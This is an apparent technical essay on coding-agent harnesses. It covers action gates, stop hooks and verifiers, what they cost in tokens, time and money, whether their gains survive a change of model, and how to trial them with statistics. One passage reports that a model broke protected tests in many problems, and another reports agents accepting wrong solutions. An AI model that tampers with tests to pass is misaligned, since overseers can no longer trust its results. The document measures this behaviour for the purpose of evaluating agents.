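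Many rules combine a part that takes judgement with a part that doesn't, and the builder can split them. For example, the gate can require the agent to open the order before deciding on a refund, and leave the decision to the model or a person.

Before building a gate, a team can check its condition for a week and log the actions it would have refused, without refusing any. If agents already meet the condition, neither a gate nor an instruction is worth adding. If they don't, the easiest thing to try is a direct sentence in the instruction file, and the team can use the same log to see whether it worked. A gate is for rules that agents still break, or for actions where a single violation would do too much harm. Once the gate is built, the team should test it by attempting the forbidden action by every route the agent has, including the shell, a helper script and a failed call to the proper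 tool, as *Before the First Edit?* did with its 39 actions.

### When a gate should give way

A gate with no exceptions can leave the agent stuck if its condition is badly written or only someone else can meet it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) notes that some required steps in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, use tools that only the customer can operate. An agent blocked by a condition it cannot meet can keep trying until its budget runs out.

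If an action can be undone, the gate can let the agent through after a few refusals and record the unmet condition. ECLoop does this after three refusals, which suits code edits because tests and a reviewer come later. A refund, a deletion or a message to a customer should stay blocked until the condition is met, so the agent needs another legitimate way to end the run, such as asking the user, passing the case to a person or finishing with an explanation. If the gate itself crashes, it should likewise allow actions that can be undone and block the others. Claude Code carries out the action by default when a hook crashes, which is tolerable for a reminder to read a file but not for a limit on payments.

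The record of refusals also shows whether the condition is sound. If agents usually meet it after one refusal, the gate is working as intended. If they usually reach the limit, the condition is probably wrong or impossible to meet, and the team should rewrite it before considering a higher limit.

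## What the checks cost in tokens, time and money

When a check refuses an action, the harness sends the model the whole history again, and the model has to write another tool call. Whether the check is worth having depends on how much these extra steps cost, how long they take, and how many more tasks the agent solves with the check.

### The price of one added step

An added step costs money in three ways. The model call that requests the step processes the history so far. The request, including any reasoning, is output, which costs several times as much per token as input. The harness then adds the request and its result to the history and sends both with every later call.

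Prompt caching makes most of this repetition cheap. The provider keeps a processed copy of the start of the input and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists the model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, writing text to a five-minute cache costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.10. That is a twentieth of the input price, compared with a tenth for most of the company's models. NDTV Profit's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 Launched* (2026) reported a cache-read price of $0.20 in late September, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, reported the cut to $0.10 on October 7. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, a cache write costs 1.25 times the input price and a read costs a tenth of it, according to IntuitionLabs (2026).

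With caching, one added step costs:

*H*·*r* + *o*·*p* + (*o* + *m*)·*w* + (*n* − 1)·(*o* + *m*)·*r*

*H* is the number of tokens already in the history, *o* is the number the model writes, *m* is the number in the result, and *n* is the number of later calls that include these *o* + *m* new tokens. The prices per token are *p* for output, *w* for a cache write and *r* for a cache read. Without caching, the step costs (*H* + *n*·(*o* + *m*)) times the input price, plus *o*·*p*.

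A hypothetical run of 50 model calls starts with 15,000 tokens of instructions and grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, 300 of them written by the model. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, the run costs about 74 cents with caching and $6.55 without it. On turn 10, when the history is 33,000 tokens long, the agent reads a 4,000-token file. The harness sends the file's text with each of the 40 later calls, billed at the cache-write price for the first call and the cache-read price for the other 39.

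| Price of repeated input | File's text alone | Whole step |
|---|---|---|
| Full price, no caching | 32.0 cents | 41.3 cents |
| A tenth of the input price, plus the write charge | 4.1 cents | 5.4 cents |
| A twentieth, Sonnet 5.5's current rate, plus the write charge | 2.6 cents | 3.4 cents |

The step's position in the run matters less than it would without caching. A late result appears in fewer later calls, but the request for it has a longer history behind it. At Sonnet 5.5's current prices:

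| Added step | At turn 10 | At turn 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a 4,000-token file | 3.4 cents | 2.6 cents |
| A check or refusal that returns 100 tokens | 0.9 cents | 1.4 cents |

A gate can cost more than the inspection it requires. If an agent proposes to overwrite a 4,000-token file and the gate rejects the edit, the rejected text costs 4 cents as output. It also stays in the history, which brings the total to about 7 cents by the end of the run, twice the price of reading the file. The agent can avoid this cost if it knows the requirement before it writes the edit, as with ECLoop's list of missing evidence.

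Fixed instructions cost little by comparison. A 1,000-token instruction file adds about 0.7 cents to the 50-call run, so the 20% cost increase that Gloaguen and colleagues measured with such files probably came mostly from the extra searches and test runs rather than the text itself.

By the same arithmetic, a review costs less when a verifier does it in a fresh session. Suppose a review takes 20 calls, each adding 1,500 tokens, 300 of them output. If the agent does the review in its own conversation after call 50, it rereads more than 113,000 tokens of history on every call, and the review costs about 39 cents. A verifier that starts with 8,000 tokens costs about 19 cents, even though it has to open the files again.

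### What breaks the cache

A cache works only if each call starts with exactly the same text as the one before. A changing date or random identifier near the top of the system prompt is enough to prevent this. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a comparison of coding agents by the Belgian research centre imec, version 2.1.233 of Claude Code had this problem and reused only 29.8% of its input from the cache, compared with 97.4% for a repaired version. Imec ran the model on rented processors, so no provider billed for the difference. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, the input cost of the 50-call run would rise from about $0.52 to $5.71, assuming that all input not read from the cache is charged at the cache-write price.

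A harness that shows the agent a changing list, such as unmet conditions or a plan, should therefore put it at the end of the input, as Fan and colleagues' harness does. Sending a 200-token list fresh with each of 50 calls costs about 2 cents in total. If the list were in the system prompt, the provider would have to process the whole history again each time the list changed.

The cache also expires. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the default lifetime as five minutes, renewed each time a call uses the cached text. A test suite that blocks the agent for eight minutes outlasts it, as does a permission dialog left open over lunch. With 100,000 tokens of history, the next call costs 25 cents to write the cache again, instead of 1 cent to read it. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, at $4 per million tokens written. This adds 15 cents to a run that writes 100,000 tokens, so it saves money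 if the agent is likely to resume work after a slow suite even once.

Shortening the history to save tokens has the same effect, because it changes text the provider has already cached. Suppose the harness cuts 20,000 tokens from the start of a 100,000-token history. Each later call then costs 0.2 cents less, but writing the other 80,000 tokens to the cache again costs 19 cents more than reading them from it, so the harness needs 96 more calls to break even. The harness may still have to cut the history to fit the context window.

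Anthropic charges five times as much for a Claude Haiku 5.5 request once its prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that limit. A check that takes the prompt from 98,000 to 102,000 tokens raises the price of every token in that call and in each later call that stays over the limit.

### Why fewer tokens can cost more

Makers of many tools claim savings from compressing what an agent reads. Weinberger and Hozez (2026) checked such claims against actual bills in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*. They had Claude Code attempt 103 tasks in seven repositories with three models, both without a compressor and with each of three compressors. Each of these four setups had 712 runs.

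The most aggressive compressor was an experimental hook that rewrote search commands to give the agent a shorter, ranked list of matches. It cut the tokens in tool results by an estimated 38.4% but raised the total cost by 6.8% (95% interval 2.8 to 11.3%). Success rates were too close to tell apart, at 97.5% with the hook and 96.2% without it.

There was little to save because tool results accounted for about 3.3% of the cost. Cache reads and writes made up about 80%, and most of that traffic was the system prompt and tool definitions. The agent saved money while searching, but compensated for what it had lost by spending about four times that saving on extra diagnosis, editing and testing. It also made its first edit nearly a turn later.

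The 3.3% share would be larger in longer runs, since these averaged fewer than five turns. But compression also produced no consistent saving in a separate set of 529 longer sessions.

Compression can also damage the evidence a check depends on. With an early version of the hook, the agent sometimes piped its search results into a command that counted matches. The hook had already shortened the results, so the command miscounted, which caused all four of that version's genuine failures. The repaired hook doesn't compress output that another program will read.

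Weinberger and Hozez also tested how much it helps to include exact source text in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one attempt, without tools, at each of 29 Go tasks. To edit a file, it had to quote the existing code exactly. Some versions of the prompt included exact copies of the relevant passages, with 30 lines of source on either side.

| What the model received | Patches that applied | Tasks solved | Relative cost | Relative cost per solved task |
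|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad context | 22 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Broad context, compressed | 9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Broad context plus exact source | 26 | 5 | 2.18 | 0.44 |
| Compressed context plus exact source | 24 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.91 |

Adding exact source to the broad context more than doubled the cost but lowered the cost per solved task. The counts are too small to rule out chance, and the researchers took the passages from a reference answer, so the model didn't have to find them. An agent that reads the wrong file incurs the cost of the text without this benefit. Cost per solved task is also a flawed measure, since the compressed context in the table scores almost as well as the best version despite solving one task compared with five.

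### One tool instead of many

Gates are easiest to build when the agent has separate tools for reading and editing. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* measured what that separation costs by running Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 93 computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench tasks, three times each. The agents had their usual tools, a shell and no editing tools, or a single tool that ran Python and shell code. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two setups.

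| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate was significant. Codex saved money on SWE-bench because one script could do several lookups and limit how much it printed. The number of model calls hardly changed (18.2 against 18.0 per run), but tool calls fell from 22.9 to 17.1, and the longest results shrank by more than half. Claude Code had to write every edit as a script, so it produced 40% more output tokens. On the tasks that all three versions usually solved, it cost only 4.1% more, so most of the extra cost came from tasks that at least one version usually failed.

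Keeping separate tools, rather than making every action a script, cost about 25% more for Codex on SWE-bench and probably nothing extra for Claude Code. For Codex, that increase is part of the cost of a read-before-edit rule, because the harness can't easily tell a read from an edit when every action is a script. The Codex figures also depend on the agent obeying a prompt not to use its usual editing tool, which couldn't be disabled. A log of its tool calls showed that it almost never used that tool.

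### Waiting

The time for one step is the wait for the model's first token, plus the time to write the output and run the tool. Suppose the first token takes 2 seconds and the model writes 100 tokens a second. A 300-token request to read a file then takes 5 seconds, since the read is almost instant. A request of the same length to run a two-minute test suite takes 125 seconds. Late in the run, though, the test request costs about half as much money as the file read if the suite passes and returns one line. A stop hook that runs the suite itself avoids the cost of that request when the tests pass.

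How much a check slows the agent also depends on whether the agent has to wait for it. The agent must wait for a gate on an edit, because the gate determines whether the edit happens, but looking up a file in a table takes only milliseconds. A type checker that runs for 20 seconds after each of ten edits adds more than three minutes if the agent waits each time. The harness can instead let the agent continue and attach the type checker's messages to a later result, but the agent may then build on a mistake for a turn or two.

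If a type checker takes 20 seconds, the test suite 120 and a reviewer 60, running them in parallel at the end of a run cuts the total from 200 seconds to 120. But a reviewer that starts immediately wastes its tokens whenever the tests fail. If the tests fail in one run out of five and a review costs 19 cents, the waste averages about 4 cents a run. Running the type checker and tests in parallel, then starting the reviewer only if both pass, avoids this waste and takes 180 seconds.

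A harness can shorten the wait further by starting the test suite in a separate copy of the repository after each edit and cancelling it if the agent edits again. The result may then be ready by the time the agent tries to finish. This uses processor time but no tokens. The result is valid only if the code hasn't changed since the suite started.

Paying for faster output shortens only part of the step. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 that writes output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. In the example, fast mode would shorten the file read by 1.8 seconds, but the test suite would take just as long.

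Cost and time can also move in opposite directions. Weinberger and Hozez tried one of their compressors, Headroom, in both Claude Code and Codex. In Claude Code, it raised the bill by 48.4%. On 40 tasks in Codex, it lowered the estimated cost by 12.5%, but the runs took more than three times as long. Codex solved 39 of the 40 tasks either way, so the slower version would have looked better on cost alone.

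Agents sometimes use up time without doing anything. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that each harness had its own typical failures, whichever model it ran. One of them, OpenCode, tended to idle in loops until time ran out. They call turns in which the agent takes no action "a per-task wait tax, not just a token tax". A check can cause such turns if it sends the agent back with only a general reminder to verify its work, because the agent can reply with a paragraph instead of acting.

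### Cost per solved task

The cost of solving a task has to include failed runs. Weinberger and Hozez divide the cost of all runs by the number of successes.

A comparison by imec reports that the choice of harness and model can double the cost of a solved task from $0.35 to $0.70. But those figures match the total cost divided by all 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks attempted. Dividing by the tasks solved gives about $0.69 and $1.41. The costs are processor rental for the whole test.

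| Model | Harness | Solved, of 64 | Agent hours | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Codex | 31 | 14.5 | $9.40 | $0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 33 | 16.6 | $10.26 | $0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi | 28 | 15.5 | $10.17 | $0.36 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex | 33 | 6.6 | $22.88 | $0.69 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 32 | 15.3 | $45.04 | $1.41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Pi | 32 | 15.9 | $45.04 | $1.41 |

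The doubling appears only with GLM-5.3-Flash, where Codex needed less than half as many input tokens as Claude Code and finished in about half the time. Slow test suites cost more on processors rented by the hour than with a provider that bills by the token, because the renter also pays for waiting time. The Pi figures leave out runs in which an agent repeated itself until the four-hour limit. Vats and Golev found a larger difference between harnesses, with up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. The harnesses in both comparisons differ in many ways besides their checks, so neither comparison shows how much a particular check adds to token use or running time. None of these studies counted unverified actions.

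To price a check, let *c* be the average cost of a run and *p* the success rate without it. The check adds *k* to the cost of each run and *g* to the success rate, after subtracting any tasks it breaks. It lowers the cost per solved task when

*k* < *g* · *c* / *p*

In the 50-call example, *c* is 74 cents. Suppose *p* is 70% and the check costs 5 cents a run, roughly the price of one extra file read and one refusal.

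| Over 100 tasks | Total cost | Solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $74 | 70 | $1.06 |
| The check rescues 3 runs | $79 | 73 | $1.08 |
| The check rescues 6 runs | $79 | 76 | $1.04 |

The check breaks even if it rescues 4.7 runs in every 100. That number falls if failed runs cost more than successful ones, which is likely when an agent keeps trying until it reaches a limit. If a failure costs $1.14 and a success 57 cents, the average run still costs 74 cents, but each rescue also saves 57 cents, so the check breaks even at about 3 rescues in 100 runs.

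Guo and colleagues' debugging step for SWE-bench Pro nearly breaks even on cost per solved bug. It raised the average cost per bug by 23% and the five models' mean success rate from 50.5% to 59.4%, a relative gain of 18%. If the average cost covers the same five models, the cost per solved bug rose from $1.03 to $1.08. On the easier SWE-bench Verified, it rose from about $0.31 to $0.57, because there were fewer failures to fix. Some checks at least break even without any gain in success, because they make runs cheaper. ECLoop used fewer tokens overall, and a to-do list cut costs for Fan and colleagues' two strongest models.

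Cost per solved task treats a failure as costing no more than another attempt. That is reasonable when something reliable, such as a complete test suite, detects the failure and restarts the agent. In ordinary use, a developer may first have to notice that the patch is wrong. If that takes ten minutes and the developer is paid $60 an hour, each failure costs $10 in the developer's time, and a 5-cent check pays for itself if it prevents one failure in 200 runs. A bad patch that reaches customers costs far more.

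A gain this small would be very hard to detect in a trial. If the check changes the outcome of 8% of tasks, about the share that changed in Xu and colleagues' comparison for MiniMax-M2.5 in mini-swe-agent, confirming a half-point improvement would take roughly 13,000 tasks. A team can learn more from its own log of refusals. Suppose running the check on 1,000 tasks costs $50, and a developer finds 20 refusals after which the agent corrected a real mistake. Each correction then cost $2.50, and the team can judge whether those mistakes would have cost more to find later.

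## Checking that a gain survives a change of model

Teams that run coding agents change models often, and a check that was worth running with one model may only add overhead with the next, because its benefit depends on what the agent would do without it. The team therefore has to test the check again with the new model to decide whether to keep it.

### Why a check stops helping

The new model may already do what the check enforces. A read-before-edit gate with nothing to block adds almost no overhead, but a mandatory review still runs every time, even after the faults it used to catch have gone. A gate can also get in the way if the new model inspects code by a different route. If the model reads files through the shell and the harness records only its own read tool, the gate blocks edits to code the agent has just read.

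A stronger model also fails less often, so a verifier has fewer failures to fix and more correct work it could spoil. A verifier that helped the old model can therefore make the new one's results worse.

An instruction written for an old model may also be too strong for a new one. Suppose a team's previous model would not run the tests, so the team wrote "ALWAYS run the full test suite after EVERY edit", and the model then ran them after three edits in ten. If the suite takes two minutes, a new model that runs it after all ten edits spends 20 minutes on tests instead of six. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes a similar problem in code review. If the prompt tells the reviewer to be conservative or to report only severe issues, Opus 5 may take this literally and report less. Anthropic advises asking for every finding and filtering them in a separate pass.

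A harness change can help a weaker, cheaper model more than a stronger one. ECLoop gained more with GPT-5-mini than with the stronger MiniMax-M2.5. Fan and colleagues tested four models, and a to-do list raised the resolve rate only for the weakest. Their dedicated file tools beat a plain shell with some of the models but not others.

### A harness moved to other models

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, tuned a whole harness for one model in April and then moved it to others. Their system, AHE, edits the harness automatically while the model stays the same. It starts from a harness with a single tool, a shell, so that any later gain comes from something AHE added. Each round has four steps:

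1. A coding agent attempts the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 twice.
2. Another agent reads the trajectories and writes a report on why each task failed or succeeded.
3. A third agent edits the harness. For each edit, it lists the tasks it expects to fix and those it might break.
4. After the next round, AHE compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that didn't work.

All three agents ran on GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. The 77.0% comes from the best of the ten rounds, measured on the same tasks that guided the edits, so it probably overstates the gain.

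Lin, Liu and colleagues then froze the harness and ran it with three other models on the same benchmark.

| Model | Starting harness | AHE's harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort (used for tuning) | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |

They also ran GPT-5.4 at medium and extra-high effort, and it gained 2.3 points at each. They take this to mean that weaker models depend more on the harness, because a stronger model works out the same habits for itself. The table only partly supports this. All three other models gained more than GPT-5.4 did at medium or extra-high effort, but Gemini, by far the weakest, gained the least of the three. On 89 tasks, 2.3 points is two tasks and 10.1 points is nine.

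The drop from 7.3 points to 2.3 happened without any change of model. Lin, Liu and colleagues attribute it to AHE's step budget and time limit, which suited GPT-5.4 at high effort. At extra-high effort, more runs exceeded the time limit and counted as failures. A gate has similar limits, such as three refusals or a 480-second timeout, and a team should retest them when it changes the effort setting.

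On a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the frozen harness raised GPT-5.4's resolve rate only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks in 500, but cut tokens per run by 12%. Two rival methods, ACE and TF-GRPO, write lessons from earlier runs into the model's prompt. With lessons from Terminal-Bench runs, they scored 74.6% and 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below the starting harness, and used 29% and 11% more tokens. The lessons went into every model call, whether or not they applied to the task.

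### Which parts of the harness carried the gain

Lin, Liu and colleagues also put one part of AHE's harness at a time into the starting harness, using GPT-5.4 at high effort.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | The 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With AHE's memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With AHE's tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With AHE's middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
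| With AHE's system prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All of AHE's parts | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The memory holds 12 lessons about cases the agent got wrong. The tools are mainly a long shell program that shows the agent relevant requirements from files near each command. Middleware is code the harness runs between steps. AHE's middleware includes a stop gate that makes the agent run one check resembling the benchmark's grader before it finishes. The system prompt adds 79 lines of general working rules.

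Only the system prompt lowered the overall result, by 2.3 points. Lin, Liu and colleagues conclude that concrete structure transfers between tasks and models, but written strategy does not. A difference of two tasks out of 89 is too small to support that conclusion on its own, though it fits the trials in which AGENTS.md files raised costs without a clear gain in success. The team also suggests that the prompt's rules depend on the other parts, so the prompt might work better with them than it did alone.

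The parts also overlap. Memory, tools and middleware gained 11.1 points when added separately, but the full harness gained only 7.3. On the hard tasks, memory alone beat the full harness by 10 points, or three tasks. Lin, Liu and colleagues explain that the memory, the middleware and the system prompt all push the agent to check its work before finishing, so they use up turns on repeated checks. A team that has added a prompt, a stop hook and a reviewer over several model generations could have the same problem, and should test removing each one as well as all of them.

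The ablation used only the model that AHE had tuned for, so it doesn't show which parts helped DeepSeek or Gemini. The stop gate may have contributed nothing on those two models.

AHE's record of predictions shows why a team can't judge a check just by reasoning about its purpose. Of the tasks that the editing agent expected an edit to fix, 33.7% were fixed, and these made up 51.4% of all fixes, roughly five times better than guessing. Of the tasks it expected an edit to break, 11.8% broke, and these made up 11.1% of all breakages, only about twice as good as guessing. People may do better, but the damage from a check is generally harder to foresee than the benefit, because it appears on tasks that nobody was thinking about when they wrote the check.

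### Failures that stay with the harness

Some faults seem to come from the harness, whichever model runs in it. Vats and Golev studied this in an ICML 2026 workshop paper. Before running anything, they drew 50 tasks at random from Terminal-Bench Pro, in proportion to its eight categories. Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 each attempted every task once in each of three harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, for a total of 300 runs. The prompts were nearly the same, and each run had a 15-minute limit. Goose and OpenHands also had a 40-turn limit, which OpenCode could not enforce in this setup.

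Vats and Golev then sorted the failures by type.

| Harness and model | Solved | Reasoning | Verification | Out of time | Out of turns | Hang or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen | 23 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Goose, MiniMax | 17 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| OpenCode, Qwen | 25 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax | 22 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenHands, Qwen | 25 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
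| OpenHands, MiniMax | 21 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Verification failures, in which the agent accepted a plausible but wrong solution, occurred only in OpenHands, and with both models. OpenHands was also the harness with explicit verification steps, so those steps did not stop agents from accepting wrong answers. Vats and Golev describe Goose as a harness that stops when it is stuck, which accounts for its many reasoning failures.

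The pattern for OpenCode is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper characterises OpenCode by timeouts and idle loops, but its most common failure was in reasoning, as was Goose's. Goose also behaved differently with the two models, running out of turns once with Qwen and eight times with MiniMax.

The pass rates are too uncertain to rank the harnesses. OpenCode and OpenHands each passed 50% of the tasks with Qwen and 46% with MiniMax, while Goose passed 48% and 38%. The largest gap, OpenCode's 8-point lead over Goose with MiniMax, has a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. With Qwen, OpenCode's 2-point lead over Goose has an interval from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 in Goose's. Some of the solved counts in the table are also one or two lower than the counts calculated from the pass rates.

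The kind of failure that inspection checks target also persists across many models. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers seven models in each of three harnesses and attributes between 44% and 80% of failed runs, depending on the model and harness, to what it calls epistemic errors, in which the agent misuses information. That category is broader than unverified actions.

### What vendors advise for newer models

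Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompting advice for particular models, and the advice changes from one generation to the next. The table draws on Anthropic's guide to Opus 5, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* for its current models, and OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5.

| Model | Advice about older instructions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Soften "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to "Use this tool when..." |
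| Claude Opus 4.6 | Replace general demands for thoroughness, such as "If in doubt, use [tool]", with specific ones |
| Claude Opus 5 | Remove instructions to verify or double-check, and separate verification steps in the harness |
| Other current Claude models | Ask the model to verify its answer against stated criteria before it finishes |
| GPT-5.5 | State what tests you expect, what counts as acceptable, and when to continue or ask for help |

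Anthropic explains its Opus 4.6 advice by saying that the model explores more before it starts work, so prompts that pushed earlier models to be thorough can now make it gather far more context than it needs. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports that instructions to verify cause too much checking, and that removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality". By contrast, OpenAI asks developers using GPT-5.5 to define success criteria and stopping rules, especially for long runs with many tool calls.

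Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Anthropic moved the instructions for verification and code review into skills, which are files of guidance that the agent opens when it needs them. Claude Code also no longer requires newer models to read a file before editing it.

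Neither the post nor the Opus 5 guide gives results, the number of tasks or a count of unverified edits. An evaluation of a few hundred tasks could easily fail to detect a two-point loss. The cut also removed many other instructions, including rules about comments and planning documents, so we can't tell how it affected verification in particular.

The advice is also hard to apply to later models. The general guide names only Opus 5 as the exception to its self-check advice, so it is unclear whether to restore the instruction for Opus 5.5. It lists verification on coding tasks among the things that changed in Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It still offers a prompt telling the model that it "MUST read the file before answering", wording of the kind it tells developers to soften for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When a technique names a model, the guide's general rule is to treat it as measured on that model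 and re-check it before using it with another.

The Opus 5 guide's phrase "separate verification steps" could also cover a stop hook that runs the tests. But the argument about wasted tokens mostly doesn't apply to such a hook, because it uses tokens only when a test fails.

### Where the trials stop

No published trial appears to have run a coding agent on a model released since mid-2026 both with and without a single gate, required test run or verifier. EviACT's comparison of enforced and advisory checks used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The trials of prompts telling the agent to reproduce the bug used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, Pan and colleagues' verifier ran with GPT-5.4, and the test of one model reviewing another's programs used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

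Studies with newer models compare whole harnesses. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models, including GPT-5.6, in Codex, OpenHands and Pi, and compared each harness with mini-swe-agent on the same 58 coding problems. None of the three raised any model's success rate. The change ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 in OpenHands to a loss of 29.3 percentage points for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex, and five of the 12 comparisons showed clear losses. GLM-5.3-Flash also broke protected tests in 36% to 62% of problems in the three richer harnesses, compared with 26% in mini-swe-agent. A harness that doesn't hurt one model's results can therefore make another's much worse.

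*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three harnesses (mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode) on 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. A 5-point gap between two equally large groups of runs would explain only about 0.25% at a success rate near 50%, so the harness's 0.3% is not necessarily negligible. Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two harnesses.

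In the same study, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. This held for all three models, after allowing for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. Doubling the odds would raise a 50% success rate to 67%. A stop hook enforces this final test, but it might not produce the same gain, because an agent may be more likely to run a final test when its work is already going well.

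### Running the check on and off

A team can answer the question for its own model by running the same tasks with the check on and with it off.

1. **Choose the tasks before seeing any results.** Past changes from the team's own repositories, with reliable tests, are better than a public benchmark that the model may have seen. Leave out tasks that the team used to write or tune the check.
2. **Keep everything else the same.** Both arms need the same model version, effort setting, prompt, tools, time limit and software environment. Run them in the same period, because a provider can change its default settings. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 13 runs failed because the harness gave the agent a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used.
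3. **Evaluate the condition in both arms.** With the check off, the harness still tests each commitment action against the condition and logs the result, but lets every action through.
4. **Grade both patches for each task.** Record the tasks that only the run with the check solved (fixed) and those that only the run without it solved (broken).
5. **Add up tokens, money and time, including failed runs.**

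The switch takes one extra argument:

```python
def gate(action, session, enforce):
    missing = unmet_conditions(action, session)
    held = enforce and bool(missing) and session.holds(action) < 3
    log(task=session.task, enforce=enforce, action=action.id,
        missing=missing, ran=not held)
    return refuse(missing) if held else allow()
```

An action counts as unverified if the log shows that something was missing and the action still ran. The count includes every violation when the check is off, and only the actions that the gate released after three refusals when it is on. Both arms also need to compare file hashes before and after each shell command, or the count will miss edits that never reached the gate. An instruction or a reviewer has no on/off switch, so the team adds or removes it and uses the same logging in both arms.

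Here is an invented result for 300 tasks:

| | Check off | Check on |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that ran | 1,500 | 1,460 |
| Unverified edits that ran | 140 | 11 |
| Edits refused | 0 | 118 |
| Tasks solved | 210 (70%) | 228 (76%) |
| Average cost per run | $0.74 | $0.79 |
| Cost per solved task | $1.06 | $1.04 |
| Average time per run | 9.0 minutes | 9.6 minutes |

A change in the number of unverified edits becomes clear after far fewer tasks than a change in the number of solved tasks. A fall from 140 to 11 would be obvious after 50 tasks. If the new model had made only five unverified edits with the check off, the team would know that the model already inspects before it edits, whatever its pass rate.

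### How many tasks are enough

The 18 extra solved tasks in the table could come from 27 tasks fixed and 9 broken. A team can use McNemar's test (1947) to check whether that split could be chance. The test ignores tasks that came out the same in both arms. If the check made no difference, each remaining task would be equally likely to be fixed or broken. The test gives the probability, *p*, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed under that assumption.

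With *b* fixed, *c* broken and *n* = *b* + *c*, the exact two-sided version, for any uneven split, is

*p* = 2 · [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + ... + C(*n*, min(*b*, *c*))] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of *n*.

Suppose the team had run only 100 tasks, and the check fixed 9 and broke 3. Twelve coins can fall in 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely ways, and 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 of these have three or fewer tails. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives 598 / 4,096, so *p* is about 0.15. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result could be due to chance.

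With 27 fixed and 9 broken, the same sum gives 135,142,796 out of 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736. Doubled, that is a *p* of about 0.004.

| | 100 tasks | 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both arms | 67 | 201 |
| Fixed by the check | 9 | 27 |
| Broken by the check | 3 | 9 |
| Failed in both arms | 21 | 63 |
| Gain | 6 points | 6 points |
| Rough 95% interval for the gain | −0.7 to 12.7 | 2.1 to 9.9 |
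| *p* | 0.15 | 0.004 |

The gain is 6 points in both columns. If a team had tested the old model on 300 tasks and the new one on 100, it might conclude from the *p*-values that the gain had disappeared, although the two results differ only in the number of tasks. The team should compare the gains and their intervals, preferably on the same tasks for both models. Showing that a gain has shrunk takes about twice as many tasks per model as showing that it exists, because both gains are uncertain.

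The test's power depends on the number of tasks whose result changed, 12 or 36 here, and adding tasks that both arms solve doesn't help. If a check really fixes three tasks for each one it breaks, a trial with 12 changed tasks will reach significance only about 39% of the time. With 30 changed tasks, the chance is about 80%, which requires a trial of about 250 tasks if 12% of them change.

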